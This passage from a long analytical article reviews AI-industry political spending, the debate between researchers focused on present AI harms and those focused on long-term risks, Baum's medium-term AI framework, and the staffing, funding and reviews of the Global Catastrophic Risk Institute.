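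A much larger effort, Leading the Future, began in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it was a $100 million network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on US elections. Its backers include Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Washington Post's *Super PAC aims to drown out AI critics in US midterms* (2025) described one of its purposes as quashing the debate over whether AI might overpower humanity. That is close to what Baum had feared, but it is the newspaper's description of the backers' intentions.

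A rival network, Public First, supports tighter rules and has Anthropic's backing. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic donated to a nonprofit associated with the network but barred it from using the money for elections. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, separately gave the network $1 million.

The two networks put $50.7 million into the 2026 primaries, and 42% of it went into one New York race. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law, lost that race despite Public First's support. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence that voters rejected the issue. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the total for the election cycle at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress.

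Election spending is different from funded doubt, and the advertisements often had nothing to do with superintelligence. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement from Leading the Future's Republican arm that praised a candidate as a "MAGA warrior". It did not explicitly mention AI, saying only that he supported technology investment in Texas to "defeat China".

The network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, comes closer to the tobacco industry's methods. It doesn't have to disclose its donors, according to Citation Needed, a project that tracks political spending. The group claims more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters, but Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to recruit them, or about a dollar each. The group also admitted to fake Twitter accounts, including one that posed as an anti-AI activist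 and posted violent rhetoric, but called them parody accounts run by an outside vendor. OpenAI said it did not direct Leading the Future's activities and that groups working on AI policy should not use such tactics.

Other charges are less certain:

- The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* presents the fake accounts as a deliberate false-flag operation. The group campaigns against the industry, and the admission covers the accounts but not the intent.
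- Obsolete, a newsletter, reports that a contractor for Build American AI used AI "journalists" to smear critics of the industry. Leading the Future replied that it had not known about the platform and that a vendor seemed to be responsible.
- Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) relays Sledge's finding that the network routed over $30 million through new Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.
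- Techdirt's *Right Wing Influencers Caught Copy Pasting Identical Rants Against New AI Regulations* points to posts that share the same wording and even the same typos. This suggests coordination but does not identify who arranged it.

In his companion paper, Baum warned that governments, as well as industry, might spread disinformation about superintelligence. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company banned for trying to manipulate American debates about technology policy. Industry groups have also blamed China for opposition to data centers, but they admitted to Axios that they could not say how much of it came from there (*China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*, 2026). Activists called the claim a way to deflect attention from real local anger.

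### How the forecast held up

Baum's first paper lists four themes that Peter Jacques and colleagues found in organized skepticism about environmental problems. The AI industry's campaign matches some of them much better than others:

- Denying the scientific findings: rare. Andreessen's essay is the clearest case. He later gave Leading the Future $25 million, but he made his argument openly and may well believe it.
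- Ranking other problems higher: common. An agency employee said that Build American AI's influencer campaign aimed to present China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans.
- Opposing regulation: central. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws.
- Casting critics as enemies of progress: common. The network promised at its launch to oppose policies that "stifle innovation".

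The money, the front organizations and the resistance to regulation all appeared, but paid doubt about superintelligence itself has played a small part. One likely reason is that AI companies, unlike cigarette makers, raise money by promising ever more powerful products. A company that has promised investors superintelligence would have trouble convincing legislators that it can't be built.

Baum also expected politicized skepticism to be highly effective, but the broader campaign has not been so far. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In Utah, Doug Fiefia won a state Senate race after months of criticizing AI super PACs, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Illinois passed an AI safety law. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen,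 a watchdog group, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated public dislike of data centers and of AI systems whose makers say they will "automate jobs and maybe kill us all". The companies' own warnings may have undercut their campaign, a problem the tobacco industry took care to avoid. Still, voters were mostly angry about data centers and jobs, so the elections were a poor test of whether paying to spread doubt about superintelligence would work.

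Baum's forecast was also hard to get wrong, because nearly anything companies did would have matched part of it. He wrote that they might question the danger, deny that superintelligence is possible, praise their own safety measures over their rivals', or express concern in order to look responsible. From now on, companies may be most tempted to praise their own safety measures, because they can promise superintelligence to investors while assuring everyone else that their version will be harmless. Outsiders would find that assurance particularly hard to check, since the company would hold most of the evidence.

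## Present harms, distant risks and the AI in between

Many of the people who accuse AI companies of selling fear study the harm that AI already does, such as racial bias in software that courts use to assess criminals. For a decade they have argued with people who worry more about losing control of future systems. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) calls the two groups presentists and futurists.

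Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, made the presentist case in The New York Times in 2016, calling the "hand-wringing" over superintelligence a distraction from the sexism and racism in algorithms already in use. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Futurists could be just as dismissive of present problems, most of which look small beside a future AI that might kill everyone and prevent all later generations. Baum points out the irony that both sides start from equality, since opponents of racial bias want people to count equally whatever their race, and futurists want the same whatever century people live in.

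### Baum's proposal for a truce

Baum (2016) had already argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that nobody needs to choose between the two concerns, because some actions help with both. People who disagree about priorities can support those actions together, and the time they spend arguing is time they could have spent on the work. His 2018 paper describes three kinds of joint action:

- Norms: persuade AI researchers to treat the effects of their work on society as part of their job. Baum would start with current issues, such as discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, because researchers are more willing to discuss them. He expects the habit to last until today's distant problems become current ones.
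- Technical research: work on problems that arise in present and future systems alike. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues on preventing unintended harm, which people in both camps praised.
- Policy: use today's issues to teach lawyers and officials about AI, bring AI experts into government and set up lasting institutions. Lawmakers can also word rules generally, so that they still apply when the technology changes.

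Baum also wanted to replace the quarrel with one between "societalists", who develop AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who develop it for its own sake. He rewrote Crawford's paragraph to make "intellectual triumphalism" the distraction.

This realignment no longer fits AI development well. In GCRI's 2020 survey, more than half of the AGI projects said they wanted to benefit humanity, so the label "societalist" doesn't distinguish the companies from their critics. The realignment also leaves out profit, which now drives much more AI development than curiosity does.

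The three joint actions have held up better, but Baum chose cases in which both sides gain. Suppose a regulator has 20 inspectors, who can either audit hiring software or test the most capable models. Presentists and futurists could agree on all three actions and still disagree about how to assign the inspectors.

In a partial answer on the Future of Life Institute's website (2018), Viktoriya Krakovna wrote that she saw little competition for money or talent, because people choose causes they care about, so someone who cares mainly about social justice is unlikely to work on superintelligence anyway. She thought media attention was scarcer, but that current concerns could in theory have nearly all of it. Her argument is plausible for donors and researchers, but less so for a government with one budget and a crowded legislative calendar.

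### Defining the medium term

Two years later, Baum looked for common ground in the period between the two camps' concerns. Baum (2020), in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, lists six things that "near", "medium" and "long" could refer to: the date, how feasible the AI is, how certain people are about it, how capable it is, how large its impacts are and how urgent it is. He then uses a different one for each end of the scale:

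| Term | Definition | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Near | AI that exists, or that developers have a clear path to building and deploying without major breakthroughs | Feasibility |
| Medium | AI that comes after the near term and before the long term | Both boundaries |
| Long | AI with at least human-level general intelligence | Capability |

The definition of near-term AI covers certainty only through the word "clear" and sets no dates. The US Air Force plans to fly its B-52H bombers through the 2050s. If it installed the AI of 2020 in them and never replaced it, that AI would still count as near-term thirty years later.

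The mixed definition reflects how people argue, since presentists tend to talk about feasibility and futurists about capability. But it allows the near term and the long term to overlap. If a company had a clear path to human-level AI, that AI would be both near-term and long-term, leaving no medium term. Baum came close to saying this when he noted that some researchers expected human-level AI quite soon.

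Baum's "medium-term AI hypothesis" is that there is an intermediate period that matters to both presentists and futurists. Autonomous weapons are a good example. Baum wrote that the AI of the time could not adequately tell soldiers from civilians, but that medium-term AI might. Presentists would therefore have reason to follow the subject, and futurists would worry that such weapons could contribute to an arms race towards more advanced AI.

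The alternative is a "dead zone", in which AI is too uncertain to interest presentists and too modest to interest futurists. Whether this happens depends largely on how long the medium term lasts. Suppose presentists' interest halves with every five years into the future, and futurists' interest halves with every five years before human-level AI arrives. If it arrives in 10 years, both camps keep half their interest at the midpoint. If it takes 50 years, both are down to about 3%. These numbers are invented, and Baum's curves were also only illustrative. He reasoned from the two camps' values to what they should care about, and left it to later research to ask them what they do care about.

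### Four topics

Baum tested the hypothesis on four topics and found mixed support.

Baum's strongest case was governance institutions, because they last a long time. The United Nations dates from 1945, and its Security Council still has the same five permanent seats. Canada and France had recently proposed an international panel on AI, similar to the one on climate change. Its early documents covered matters like privacy and the future of work and did not mention AGI, but Baum thought people interested in AGI could join and raise it.

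Collective action, meaning how rival developers could avoid a race that sacrifices safety, was less clear. Baum considered three remedies:

- Government regulation would probably be modest. He thought a world authority with the power to stop dangerous projects by force was very unlikely, since states guard their sovereignty.
- Private owners of a scarce resource can protect it by controlling access. Makers of advanced chips could in principle demand caution from their customers, but other people would get most of the benefit.
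- Developers could organize themselves, as some had in the Partnership on AI, which also includes human rights groups. It was too young to judge.

The main question about corporate development was whether work towards AGI would make money along the way, called "profit–R&D synergy" in GCRI's surveys. In 2020, Baum could not tell whether it would. Companies now sell the same models they are developing towards AGI, so this topic supports his hypothesis more strongly than he could have claimed then.

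Militaries plan decades ahead, and Baum thought they could be a constructive voice on safety because they want weapons that are reliable and accountable. But they may abandon their caution in a war. When asked whether the United States would go on opposing autonomous weapons, Larry Schuette of the US Office of Naval Research replied, "Is it December eighth or December sixth?" He recalled that the country had opposed unrestricted submarine warfare until the attack on Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941.

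The paper has one large gap, which is its section on medium-term techniques. Baum left it as a placeholder because he is not a computer scientist, though the hypothesis depends partly on how much of today's technology carries over into later AI. Today's leading models descend from the same basic design as GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and this makes the hypothesis more plausible.

### Do the categories fit the AI of 2026?

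One test case is a pair of OpenAI models used in academic research. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used GPT-6 Luna to score more than 3,500 papers on how they treat the other camp, and GPT-6.1 Sol to find common themes in 163 of them. The other test case is Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic restricted access to because of its skill at hacking.

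Both are near-term by Baum's definition because they already exist, and his medium term covers only AI that doesn't exist yet. But Baum said his labels were relative to 2019–2020. At that time, both would probably have counted as medium-term, since nobody had a clear path to either and neither is clearly human-level in all areas. That seems about right, because both camps have reason to worry about software that replaces research assistants or breaks into networks.

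The upper boundary is harder to apply, because "human-level" is a poor dividing line for systems that are far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. GPT-6 Luna quickly read material that would take a person months, but its scores at first agreed only moderately with the researchers' own. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.48 for one measure and 0.38 for the other. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where the reasons convinced them. Similarly, Mythos Preview's skill at hacking doesn't make it equally good at everything else.

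Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that "near" and "long" mix up four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its impacts lie, how certain they are and how extreme they could be. These questions suit Mythos Preview better than a choice between the two camps, because it is current AI whose impacts are uncertain and possibly extreme.

Their scheme also identifies a neglected subject, the long-term effects of present AI. For example, a biased algorithm might entrench inequality for generations. Baum's definition of impacts largely excludes such effects because he compares how each period's AI affects society in that same period, though he acknowledges that one could count later effects too.

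Confusing the four questions can also lead people to argue about different things. In 2016, Oren Etzioni argued that superintelligence was not a threat, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's warning did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon.

### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that futurists should care about current policies and collaborations because these may shape what comes later, and that presentists could use the futurists' forecasting and contingency planning.

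*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons without trying to settle whose reason is right. A civil rights lawyer might support outside audits of AI systems because they could catch discrimination, and a futurist might support them because they could catch deception. This is more practical than Baum's realignment because nobody has to join a new faction.

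Such agreements still require each side to tolerate the other, and in 2023 that became harder. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful AI. In May, the heads of the leading companies signed a one-sentence statement on extinction. Sætra and Danaher (2023) collected the reactions in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*. The legal scholar Ryan Calo wrote that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by accelerating trends such as inequality. Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics, called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference" and suggested that its real purpose was to slow or misdirect the European Union's coming AI Act. The linguist Emily Bender said that people worried about existential risk were "not natural allies" of those working on present harms. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres linked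 the futurists' philosophy to eugenics. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the journal Nature also urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

Sætra and Danaher recommended placing every risk on a grid of likelihood and impact and managing them all in proportion, as companies do with ordinary hazards. They tentatively rated extinction as unlikely but very high in impact, and discrimination as very likely but lower in impact. They admitted that this would not persuade critics who think that choosing which risks to discuss is itself political. Baum's truce has the same weakness, because he assumed that the camps disagree about priorities and had no answer for people who consider the other camp's ideas harmful.

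### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Crawford's claim that one worry distracts from the other is partly testable. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. Participants read five news headlines with opening text about AI's existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various outcomes.

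The table gives the average effect of reading the existential headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for running many tests:

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
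| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. In June, participants in all groups rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. The only sign of distraction was the −0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger June experiment.

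The paper's title is still somewhat stronger than its evidence. Reading five headlines once is very different from following the news for years, and people can rate two dangers highly without having to choose between them. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

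Legislators and funders do have to make trade-offs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, noting that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Nobody has tested this as rigorously as the Zurich experiments tested distraction in individuals.

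### Ignoring each other

Baum worried that the camps were wasting energy on fighting. In their research papers, at least, they hardly fight at all. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety, which roughly match the presentists and the futurists, and classified all but 19:

| How the paper treats the other field | Papers |
|---|---|
| Does not engage with it | 95.4% of the total |
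| Sets its concerns alongside without engaging deeply | 72 |
| Engages with it and looks for common ground | 59 |
| Attacks it | 32 |

Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field. But attacks made up less than 1% of the total, so ending the quarrel would free up very little research effort. The study did not cover social media, where much of the hostility appears. More is lost because people working on similar problems don't learn from one another. Both fields, for instance, study how to explain an AI system's decisions and how to tell whether a test measures what it is supposed to.

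In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. They also warn that the connection between safety and ethics depends on a few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields. But the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the field labels at random, so this concentration is mostly a feature of the whole network. The split may also be less sharp than they suggest. By their own count, 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields.

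Some institutions now bring the camps together. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI includes both safety and ethics in its name, although Roytburg and Miller note that its call for papers still tends to put them in separate tracks. The EU's AI Act, which Bryson wanted to protect, also ended up covering both present harms and distant risks. The version adopted in 2024 bans social scoring, regulates AI in hiring, and requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". This is close to what Stix and Maas had in mind, since a legislator who cared about only one of these concerns could still vote for the act.

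### What is left to argue about

Rapid progress has weakened the argument about timing. Ng's comparison with Mars made sense when nobody could study a dangerous AI system, but researchers can now test models like Mythos Preview. Experts' worries also no longer divide clearly into present harms and distant risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three of 24 risks that concerned them most for 2025–2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were picked by 26.8% of them, the centralization of power by 23.5%, and disinformation by 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6%. Each risk would have received 12.5% if the experts had chosen at random, so no single concern dominated, and the top five include worries from both camps.

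The two camps still disagree, but now less over when AI will become dangerous than over who should control it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give the example of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Safety researchers mostly worry that criminals will misuse them, while ethics researchers worry more that without them a few companies will decide who can use AI and at what price. A government has to decide whether to allow the release of a powerful open model. Even technical work, the most promising of Baum's joint actions, can involve conflicting goals. One paper in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection proves that making a system both robust against attack and protective of people's private data is harder than doing either alone, so a developer may have to give up some robustness for privacy, or some privacy for robustness.

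## How the institute is staffed, funded and run

In 2018 GCRI published six research papers, including both nuclear war models. According to *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute 2018 2019 Updates*, it did this with the equivalent of about one and a half full-time workers on a budget of around $140,000. Baum worked full-time, often for much less than the market rate. Barrett and Robert de Neufville, a political scientist who co-wrote the nuclear probability model, spent most of their time in other jobs because GCRI couldn't pay them enough to live on.

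The institute has no central office, and its founders designed it for remote work from the start. This saves rent and lets it work with senior people who don't want to move. It is also why the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted GCRI's operations relatively little.

### A project of another charity

GCRI is legally a project of Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs (SEE), a public charity that acts as its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor holds the money and provides the legal status for a project that is not itself a charity. Gifts to GCRI are tax-deductible because SEE is tax-exempt. Fiscal sponsors normally also run the payroll, keep the accounts and file the tax returns.

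SEE charged GCRI 6.5% for this, according to GCRI's *2018 Annual Report* (2018). The fee on a $250,000 donation is $16,250. On the whole 2018 budget it would have been about $9,000, less than a part-time administrator would cost. Without a sponsor, GCRI would have had to apply for charitable status, appoint a board and file its own yearly returns, a lot of paperwork for one full-time and two part-time researchers.

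The arrangement has drawbacks. A sponsor usually has the final legal say over the money. A sponsored project also doesn't normally file a public tax return, so information about GCRI's finances comes mostly from what Baum and his donors choose to publish.

### From two people to five and back to one

De Neufville began working with GCRI in 2013 and became its director of communications in 2016, but its *2019 Annual Report* (2019) describes 2019 as his first full-time year. McKenna Fitzgerald joined in 2020 as project manager and research assistant and led the second survey of AGI projects. Andrea Owe, an ethicist, began as an intern in 2018, did contract work in 2020 and became a full-time research associate in 2021, bringing the team to five, including the two founders.

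GCRI's *2021 Annual Report* (2021) mentions that Barrett, one of the five, also held positions at a cybersecurity center at the University of California, Berkeley, and at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports research on these risks.

The peak was also short. Baum dates it to 2021–2022, but de Neufville left in December 2021, and GCRI decided to wait before hiring anyone else. Fitzgerald became deputy director, then left about a year later, as did Owe. Only the two founders remained, and GCRI called 2023 "a relatively quiet year". When Barrett took his government post in late 2024, Baum was the only core team member left, though Barrett stayed on as a senior advisor.

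### Most of the money came from two donors

Baum (2025), in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists the main grants to GCRI. The table combines them with the yearly budgets that GCRI gave in its reports:

| Year | Approximate budget | Main grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2012 | – | Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens, $8,400; Skoll Global Threats Fund, $8,658 |
| 2013–2014 | – | Department of Homeland Security, $50,000; Global Challenges Foundation, $3,000 |
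| 2014–2015 | – | Department of Homeland Security, $35,000 |
| 2015–2016 | – | Department of Homeland Security, $100,000; Future of Life Institute, with money from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, $100,000; Global Challenges Foundation, $55,000 |
| 2017 | – | Gordon Irlam's foundation, $15,000 |
| 2018 | $100,000–$150,000 | Irlam, $310,000, including $250,000 for AI projects in 2019; Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, $25,000 |
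| 2019 | $250,000 | Irlam, $250,000 for AI projects in 2020 |
| 2020 | $300,000 | Jaan Tallinn, $90,000; Jed McCaleb, $50,000 |
| 2021 | $400,000 | Tallinn, $257,000; Irlam, $200,000 |
| 2022 | – | Irlam, $200,000 |
| 2024 | – | Tallinn, $53,000 |

Irlam is a philanthropist with his own foundation. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organizes grants for donors worried about humanity's long-term survival. The two 2020 grants were for general support, so GCRI could spend them on any of its work.

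The grants in the table total $1.81 million over 13 years. Irlam gave 54% of that and Tallinn 22%. From 2017 on, the two gave 95% of the grant money. Before then, the largest source was the Department of Homeland Security, through a grant program that later closed.

These shares are approximate because Baum lists only selected major grants. The EA Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute* says GCRI had received nearly $450,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022, about $50,000 more than the grants in the table. But GCRI would still depend on a few people unless smaller gifts added up to a great deal.

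This dependence shaped the research. Irlam's grant for AI projects in 2019 was as large as GCRI's whole budget that year, and all nine publications in the 2021 report were about AI. GCRI had to fit its integrated assessment around such projects.

### Why GCRI stayed small

In late 2018 Baum set out to raise $1.5 million, enough to pay himself, Barrett and de Neufville for three years, with a little left over for other help. GCRI had never raised more than about $200,000 in a year. It soon received $250,000, and its budget grew, but a year later it was still looking for up to $1.5 million.

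Baum said fundraising was hard for reasons besides donors' preference for work on single risks. Small organizations struggle to win the large grants they need to grow. Few funders supported work on global catastrophes, and US government programs generally preferred risks that seemed more probable and less speculative. He also admitted that he had "not always been the most capable fundraiser".

A shortage of money also kept GCRI from helping other groups as much as it wanted to. Funders sometimes asked GCRI which projects deserved support, but it had a conflict of interest as long as it needed their money too.

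For several years up to 2018, GCRI spent all its funds every year. From 2019 to 2021, it ended each year with enough money to run for about another year. That was an improvement, but a year's reserve gives little protection when one donor may provide half the budget or more.

The reserves at the end of 2021 would have lasted until early 2023, around the time Fitzgerald and Owe left. The timing is consistent with a shortage of money but doesn't establish that they left because of one. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founders had been major donors to work on catastrophic risk, and GCRI's *December Newsletter* (2022) described disruption across the field. Baum's list includes no grant from FTX, so any harm to GCRI was probably indirect. The list has no major grant for 2023, and the $53,000 in 2024 was about an eighth of the 2021 budget.

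### Getting more work out of a small staff

GCRI has relied heavily on people it doesn't employ. The study of long-term trajectories, which won an outstanding paper award from the journal *Foresight*, had 14 authors, including two from the Future of Humanity Institute. All nine publications in 2021 had more than one author. One of them, a paper about AI and environmental risks led by the Stockholm Resilience Centre, had 15, including Baum.

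Baum has also written papers with interns and advisees, including Kelly Hostetler, who helped model inadvertent nuclear war, and Steven Umbrello, a junior associate. Umbrello's interest in advanced nanotechnology, which Baum and nearly everyone else had been neglecting, led to a joint paper on whether the world would be better off with the technology. The journal could find only one reviewer instead of the usual two or three, and other journals asked Baum to review Umbrello's papers even though the two worked closely together. Such collaborations let GCRI cover neglected subjects cheaply, but hardly anyone else knows enough to check the results.

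Baum has used journal special issues to organize research that GCRI could not have paid for. In 2015 he and Bruce Tonn edited an issue of *Futures* on catastrophic threats to humanity. Baum wrote or co-wrote three of its articles, which fill about a third of its 96 pages, and other researchers wrote the rest. In 2020 he edited an issue of the journal *Information* on governing AI. The journal charges authors a publication fee, which GCRI offered to pay for some of them.

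The Advising and Collaboration Program began in 2019. Anyone interested in global catastrophic risk can send GCRI a short email and ask to talk. Baum and his colleagues discuss careers and research with the applicants, introduce some of them to people in the field and recruit a few for projects. Since 2021 GCRI has also named its best collaborators as fellows:

| Year | People advised | Introductions | Fellows |
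|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | More than 50 | 27 | – |
| 2020 | 50 | – | – |
| 2021 | 81 | 44 | 12 |
| 2024 | 23 | 16 | 3 |

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) wrote in its 2021 report that it had spoken with more than twice as many people as in any earlier year. This doesn't fit the figure of 50 in its report for 2020, so GCRI may have changed how it counted.

The main expense in the first year was a $150 subscription to an internet phone service, though the staff time was worth more. If each of the 81 conversations in 2021 took two hours, including preparation and follow-up, together they took about a month of one person's work.

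In return, GCRI found collaborators. Eight of the 12 fellows in 2021 had taken part in that year's program, and four participants were due to present research at the Society for Risk Analysis. The three fellows in 2024 worked on peace in East Asia, on links with insurers and undergraduate teaching, and on building up the field in Africa. By 2026, Baum put the total at over 300 students and professionals in seven years. That total doesn't show how many later found work on catastrophic risks, or how many would have done so anyway.

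### Publications per person and per dollar

GCRI lists its new publications in its annual reports. Dividing them by the number of people on the core team gives a rough measure of productivity:

| Year | Core team | Publications | Per person | Budget per publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 6 | 2.0 | $23,000 |
| 2019 | 3 | 5 | 1.7 | $50,000 |
| 2020 | 4 | 7 | 1.8 | $43,000 |
| 2021 | 5 | 9 | 1.8 | $44,000 |
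| 2022 | 4 | 9 | 2.3 | – |
| 2024 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | – |

The 2022 figure of nine comes from GCRI's *2022 Annual Report* (2022). The table's 2024 figure includes Barrett, who left late that year.

Between 2018 and 2021 the budget nearly tripled, while the number of publications rose by half. The number of research papers rose by less, because all six publications in 2018 were research papers, while the nine in 2021 included a forum post. The five in 2019 included a book review in *Science* and an essay for the BBC. GCRI said the number was low in 2019 because several papers were still in peer review, de Neufville was new to full-time work and the team had perhaps been too cautious about quality.

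But the comparison is unfair to the larger GCRI. The 2018 figure was low partly because Baum worked for so little, which an institute can't count on forever. Some of the later money paid for things that don't appear in a list of publications, such as project management and the advising program.

The small team also had trouble following up its research. The long-term trajectories paper had no dedicated funding, and Baum had no money to recruit the specialists he wanted to study how survivors might rebuild. In *AMA Seth Baum Global Catastrophic Risk Institute*, a forum reader asked him about GCRI's three biggest problems. He answered that GCRI lacks capacity, that nobody knows the best ways to reduce the risks, and that GCRI must persuade other people to act.

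### What outside reviewers thought

GiveWell's notes from a 2013 conversation with Baum are sometimes useful as a record of his views, but they are not an evaluation of his institute. GiveWell listed GCRI among six organizations working across catastrophic risks. Baum said it wasn't yet clear whether more research of this kind would be worthwhile, but that it was worth trying.

A donor who writes as Larks came closer to judging value for money by comparing each group's research with its budget in yearly reviews of AI safety charities. The reviews concentrate on AI, so they cover most of GCRI's other work only briefly. Larks wrote in 2018 that the long-term trajectories paper had "a strong claim to becoming the default reference for the topic". GCRI often quoted an outside analysis from about 2017 that called its budget "shockingly low considering their productivity".

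In a 2019 review, Larks was skeptical of charities that asked for money because they wanted much more than 18 months of reserves. Baum replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that short reserves could drive away senior people, who are more likely to have families and mortgages and can earn more elsewhere. He and his colleagues had often taken outside jobs, which supports his argument, but a donor with limited money may still do more good by funding a group that is about to run out.

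Oliver Habryka, who assessed applications for the Long-Term Future Fund, was less favorable. By Baum's account, Habryka thought GCRI's research was of high intellectual quality but wasn't confident that it did enough good. He believed GCRI wrote mainly for policymakers, and he doubted the value of approaching them while the field still understood so little. He also found GCRI's broad overviews less useful than its other papers. Baum's list of major grants includes none from the fund.

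Baum replied that GCRI wrote for several audiences, and that it had aimed its nuclear probability model at policymakers partly because the foundation that funded the work had asked it to. He suggested that the fund use outside reviewers with relevant expertise, as science agencies do, and offered to be one. He also cited evidence that reviewers tend to favor their own fields, which puts interdisciplinary work at a disadvantage.

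These were reasonable complaints about the process, but they didn't answer Habryka's main doubt. To show that GCRI's ideas mattered, Baum named three later projects that also linked near-term AI policy with long-term risks. Only one had cited GCRI, and he acknowledged he didn't know whether his work had influenced any of them.

None of these reviewers applied GCRI's own test of risk reduction per dollar. To match asteroid tracking in Barrett's example, the $1.81 million in Baum's list would have had to lower the yearly probability of catastrophe by about 7 in 100 billion for 30 years. Nobody could detect an effect that small, so the evidence would look the same whether GCRI was an excellent investment or a worthless one by its own standard.

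### Baum considers closing

In the 2024 annual report, Baum wrote that GCRI was ending the year with its smallest team ever, and he took "full responsibility" for this. He wrote that even five people was small for an organization active for a decade. He partly blamed a "siloed environment", in which funders and researchers preferred targeted work on single risks, but added that "there was still a lot that we could have done differently".

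GCRI had considered many options, including disbanding. Baum decided to continue because he still saw a need for an independent institute that works across all the risks. He thought one person could at least change direction quickly. He had spent much of the year preparing GCRI to be more successful, which included "a lot of things that I should have done a long time ago". GCRI then launched a new website, but he warned that success was not guaranteed.

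Baum's explanation is only partly convincing. The preference for single risks explains why GCRI failed to fund its integrated assessment, but not why an institute that had studied AI since 2011, and whose largest donor paid specifically for AI work, shrank just as AI became a major public concern. The weaknesses he admits in fundraising and management may have contributed more to that decline.

GCRI has one staff member left, so if he fell ill or took another job, nobody on staff could take over. He directs the institute, raises its money, runs its advising program and writes most of its work. He was the sole author of three of its five publications in 2024.

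GCRI has also acknowledged that its team lacks demographic diversity, and published a statement on the subject in January 2023. Fitzgerald and Owe had just left, so the core team was then two men who had met through a professional society. GCRI says it wants to support diversity in the wider field. Its advising program has helped by reaching people in 24 countries in 2021, but GCRI has only one employee, so it can do little to diversify its own staff.

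Baum was still executive director in the summer of 2026. *Greetings* (Baum, 2026) lists 12 pieces of work from January to August: nine short articles, a journal paper, a research report and the peace symposium. Baum wrote the report on militaries with four colleagues, and outside experts wrote the symposium's articles. The 12 pieces are more than GCRI listed in any year in the table, but most are commentary, which takes less time than the research papers that made up the 2018 total.

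## How the work reaches decision-makers, and Baum's doubts about that route

A fault tree reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. Baum and Barrett addressed this at the end of their 2017 plan for an integrated assessment, which they said "should not just be an academic exercise". They described three ways to get from analysis to action: direct advice, mainstreaming and co-benefits.

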